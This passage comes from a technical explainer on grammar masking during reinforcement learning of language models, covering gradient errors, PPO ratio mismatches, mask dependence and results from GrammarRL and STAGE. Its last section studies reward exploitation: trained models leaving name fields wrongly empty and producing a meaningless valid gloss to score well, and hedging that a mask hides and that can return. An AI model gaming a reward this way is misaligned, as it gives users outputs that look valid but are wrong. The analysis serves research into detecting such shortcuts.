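Some software samples with the mask but computes the gradient without it. Huang and Ontañón call this naive masking. Leaving out log Z adds an extra term to the update. If b is the average reward, that term is:

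```
E[ (R(s) − b) × Σ ∇log Zₜ ]
```

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of allowed tokens in texts that led to above-average rewards and lowers it in texts that led to below-average ones. A wrong answer in the right format can therefore teach the model to break the format. This change isn't visible during training because the grammar mask prevents the model from sampling blocked tokens.

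In Huang and Ontañón's game, naive masking did about as well as proper masking on most maps and better on the smallest. But its policy changed much more between updates, and on the largest map the agent needed 49% of the training time to reach the target score, compared with 18% for proper masking. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) found proper masking clearly better on the full game.

### When the sampler and the trainer use different probabilities

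Mixing masked and unmasked probabilities causes a more obvious fault in methods that reuse rollouts for several updates. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common example, divides each token's current probability by its probability at sampling time and multiplies this ratio by the advantage, which is how far the reward was above or below average. To limit large changes, PPO also computes the product with the ratio clipped to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, and uses the smaller of the two products.

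If the model has not changed, the ratio should be 1. But if the sampling software records masked probabilities and the trainer computes unmasked ones, the ratio is p/P, which equals Z. Suppose Z is 0.5:

- For a rollout with an advantage of 1, the two products are 0.5 and 0.8. PPO uses 0.5, so the token gets half the normal update.
- For a rollout with an advantage of −1, the products are −0.5 and −0.8. PPO uses −0.8, which is a constant, so the token gets no update.

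At that token, good rollouts therefore have half their normal effect on the model, and bad ones have none. The opposite mistake, using unmasked probabilities at sampling and masked ones in the trainer, gives a ratio of 2, so good rollouts have no effect on the token and bad ones have double their normal effect.

Some methods use one ratio for the whole output, so the errors from individual tokens multiply. Ten tokens with Z at 0.9 give a ratio of 0.35, which is outside the clipping range, although each token alone would be within it.

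The most direct remedy is to apply the same mask during sampling and training. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) does this for a dialogue model that picks a strategy label and then writes a reply. It computes the old and new probabilities of each label over the same set of permitted labels, uses the full vocabulary for the reply, and leaves forced formatting tokens out of the update. The trainer must either have the stored masks or run the grammar engine again.

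The trainer can also compute both probabilities without the mask. The ratio then starts at 1, so clipping works normally, but the update is the same as in naive masking.

Training software already has to handle a similar mismatch. The program that generates rollouts and the one that computes updates often assign slightly different probabilities to the same token because of rounding and other numerical differences. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the ratio that measures how far the model has changed, which PPO clips, from the ratio between the two programs' probabilities, which is handled by a separate correction. The paper does not discuss grammars, but if only the sampling program applies a mask, the second ratio is approximately Z.

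This correction for the mask changes the training objective. M(s) is the product of Z over an output s, and P(s) × M(s) equals p(s). Weighting each masked rollout by M(s), without subtracting an average reward, therefore gives the same expected update as free rollouts with zero reward for invalid output. In the earlier A and B example, weights of 0.1 and 1 turn the masked probabilities of 90% and 10% back into 9% and 10%.

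*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) applies a general correction of this type to samples from an altered distribution, and caps the weights so that very large ones can't destabilise training. A mask never produces a weight above 1, but many weights may be close to zero, in which case the team spends compute on rollouts that barely affect the model.

### Learning to depend on the mask

If the grammar allows only one token, its masked probability is 1 whatever score the model gives it. Its log-probability is therefore always 0, and the gradient is zero. This means a properly masked update does not directly train the model to produce a fixed opening such as `{"answer": `. The model's unmasked probability for the first brace could be one in a thousand both before and after training, even though the grammar forces the brace into every rollout.

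This does not matter if the mask stays on permanently. If someone later uses the model without it, the output may not follow the format. Training on other tokens could still make the format more or less likely, because all tokens share the model's parameters.

The best direct tests come from games. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to collect resources on maps of different sizes, where higher scores are better:

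| Map | Penalty for illegal moves, best setting | Mask in training and testing | Mask removed for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

Agents trained with a mask lost up to 57% of their score without it, but on the three larger maps they still did far better than agents trained with penalties.

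The penalty resembles a negative reward for unreadable output, but the comparison makes such a reward look weaker for language models than it is. The game agents started with random moves, and on the largest map only 0.3% of random choices picked a valid unit, but in Lee and colleagues' tests more than half of the open-weight models' unmasked outputs were valid.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger loss in a harder game, Craftax. The strongest masked agent scored 45.6 with the true mask and −0.9 without it. The results table lists the second score under "predicted" masks, but these agents had no trained predictor, so bad masks may have caused part of the drop.

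Their work also gives a reason to use masks. In Craftax, an agent can descend only when it stands on a staircase. Without a mask, training lowered the probability of descending elsewhere, and because of shared parameters, the probability on staircases also fell, from about 2.3% to below 0.01%. Similarly, if a strict checker rejects LaTeX in a language model's answer, training might also make the model use less LaTeX in its reasoning, where it does no harm. However, the models that stopped using `\[` in Egashira and colleagues' tests lost little accuracy.

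Zabounidis and colleagues reduced the agent's dependence on the mask by also training it to predict which moves were valid. When the agent used its own predictions as the mask, it scored 43.2, close to the 43.9 of an agent trained without masks. By analogy, a team training a language model could mix in some unmasked rollouts or fine-tune on correctly formatted examples. Both ideas are untested in this setting, so the team should measure the result without the mask.

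### GrammarRL

*GrammarRL* applies masked rollouts to language models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The models translate English into glosses (written labels for signs in a sign language), sort scientific abstracts into fields and subfields, and extract names from sentences. The last two tasks require JSON output.

The reward does not use reference answers. A frozen copy of the original model scores each output in two ways, and the reward combines them:

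- The direct reward is higher if the frozen model finds the output likely, given the input.
- The reverse reward is higher if the frozen model could reconstruct the input from the output.

Each group contains three masked samples and one output from beam search, a method that keeps several partial outputs and picks the most probable finished one. Training compares each output's reward with the average of the other three. Another term keeps the model close to the frozen copy.

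The grammar affects only how outputs are generated. The rewards and the update use unmasked probabilities, which Huang and Ontañón call naive masking. *GrammarRL* uses this approach because rescaling can hide how unlikely a valid output was under the original model. The paper does not use PPO's clipped ratio, so the Z error described above does not arise. The update still does not teach the model a fixed opening, because the opening is the same in all four outputs and their advantages sum to zero.

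The table compares the trained models with the frozen ones. All of them used the grammar, and "greedy" means the decoder always picked the most probable allowed token. Scores are out of 100.

| Task | Parameters | Frozen, greedy | Frozen, beam search | Trained, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glosses | 1 billion | 34.2 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| Glosses | 8 billion | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
| Abstracts | 1 billion | 38.4 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
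| Abstracts | 8 billion | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| Names | 1 billion | 43.5 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| Names | 8 billion | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

Training improved greedy decoding by 9.8 points on average across all tasks and sizes. Beam search on the frozen model was still better at extracting names, though it takes about three times as much generation.

These results show that a model can learn to choose better answers within a grammar. Whether masking improved the training is untested, because none of these baselines trained on unmasked rollouts. Each configuration was also trained only once, so the reported variation is across test samples, not training runs. The model also needs new training for each new grammar.

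### Adding the mask after training

A team can instead train the model to write the format without a mask, then add one when the model is deployed. Ahn, Son and Yu (2026) ran a related test in *STAGE*, but with supervised fine-tuning on correct examples rather than reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B had to copy information from a report into a JSON object that matched a given schema.

| Model | Decoding | Matches the schema | Values correct | Whole object correct |
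|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Free | 92.1% | 69.1% | 38.4% |
| Untrained | XGrammar | 95.2% | 66.9% | 34.3% |
| Trained | Free | 98.2% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Trained | XGrammar | 94.1% | 88.5% | 74.5% |

The grammar improved the structure of the untrained model's output but not the values, while training improved both. Adding the grammar to the trained model lowered schema matches by 4.1 points and correct values by 2.2 points, and barely changed the share of fully correct objects.

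The loss of 4.1 points in schema matches more likely comes from the engine, XGrammar, than from the grammar itself. XGrammar could not compile 53 of the 851 schemas, which the untrained model's figures leave out and the trained model's figures include. The loss corresponds to about 35 outputs, so problems with these schemas could account for all of it. Ahn and colleagues instead explain the loss by saying that the grammar could only remove tokens the trained model would have written correctly. But an exact mask never lowers the probability of a valid output, so it can't make schema matches rarer unless more outputs reach the token limit.

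The experiment shows that a model can learn a format well enough for a mask to add little, but it doesn't show that masks harm trained models in general. The grammar also reduced the trained model's throughput by about 12% compared with free decoding.

### Does masking stop exploitation or redirect it?

If the engine enforces the whole grammar, a mask prevents training from rewarding a trick that the grammar excludes, such as answering "3/4 or 4/3" in the rope task, because the model cannot sample that answer.

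But a properly masked update does not directly discourage hedging either, because blocked tokens have zero gradient. The model may keep its tendency to hedge, and the behaviour can return if someone removes the mask. A strict checker without a mask does train the model out of hedging, as in the earlier group of eight.

Training also still favours whichever outputs earn the most reward among those the grammar allows. The clearest evidence comes from *GrammarRL*, where the 1-billion-parameter model, trained with only the direct reward, left 23.7% of the name fields empty when they should have been filled, compared with 8.6% before training. An empty field is always valid, and the frozen model assigned high probability to such outputs.

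With only the reverse reward, the share of wrongly empty fields fell to 2.1%, but accuracy was lower than with the direct reward alone. *GrammarRL* suggests that the model filled fields that should have stayed empty or put the wrong text in them. In the gloss task, the same reward increased the occurrences of `THERE-DESC`, a valid but meaningless gloss, from 33 to 140 in 2,000 test examples. Combining the two rewards reduced both kinds of error.

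These shortcuts show that enforcing valid syntax doesn't stop a model from exploiting a poor reward. The reward here was based on the model's own probabilities, so we can't infer from them how often a model would exploit a program that compares answers with a reference. The remaining risk depends on what the grammar leaves open, and is greater for lists and free-text fields than for a single fraction.

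None of these studies trained the same language model against the same reward checker with and without a mask. Such a comparison would show whether masking reduces exploitation overall or moves it into the permitted fields. It should test both models with the mask on and off, because a trick the mask only hides would appear when the mask is off.

A team can check for the same problem during an ordinary masked run by recording Z at each step and sampling some outputs without the mask. If Z falls at the start of the answer, the model is moving away from the format even though every masked rollout still parses.
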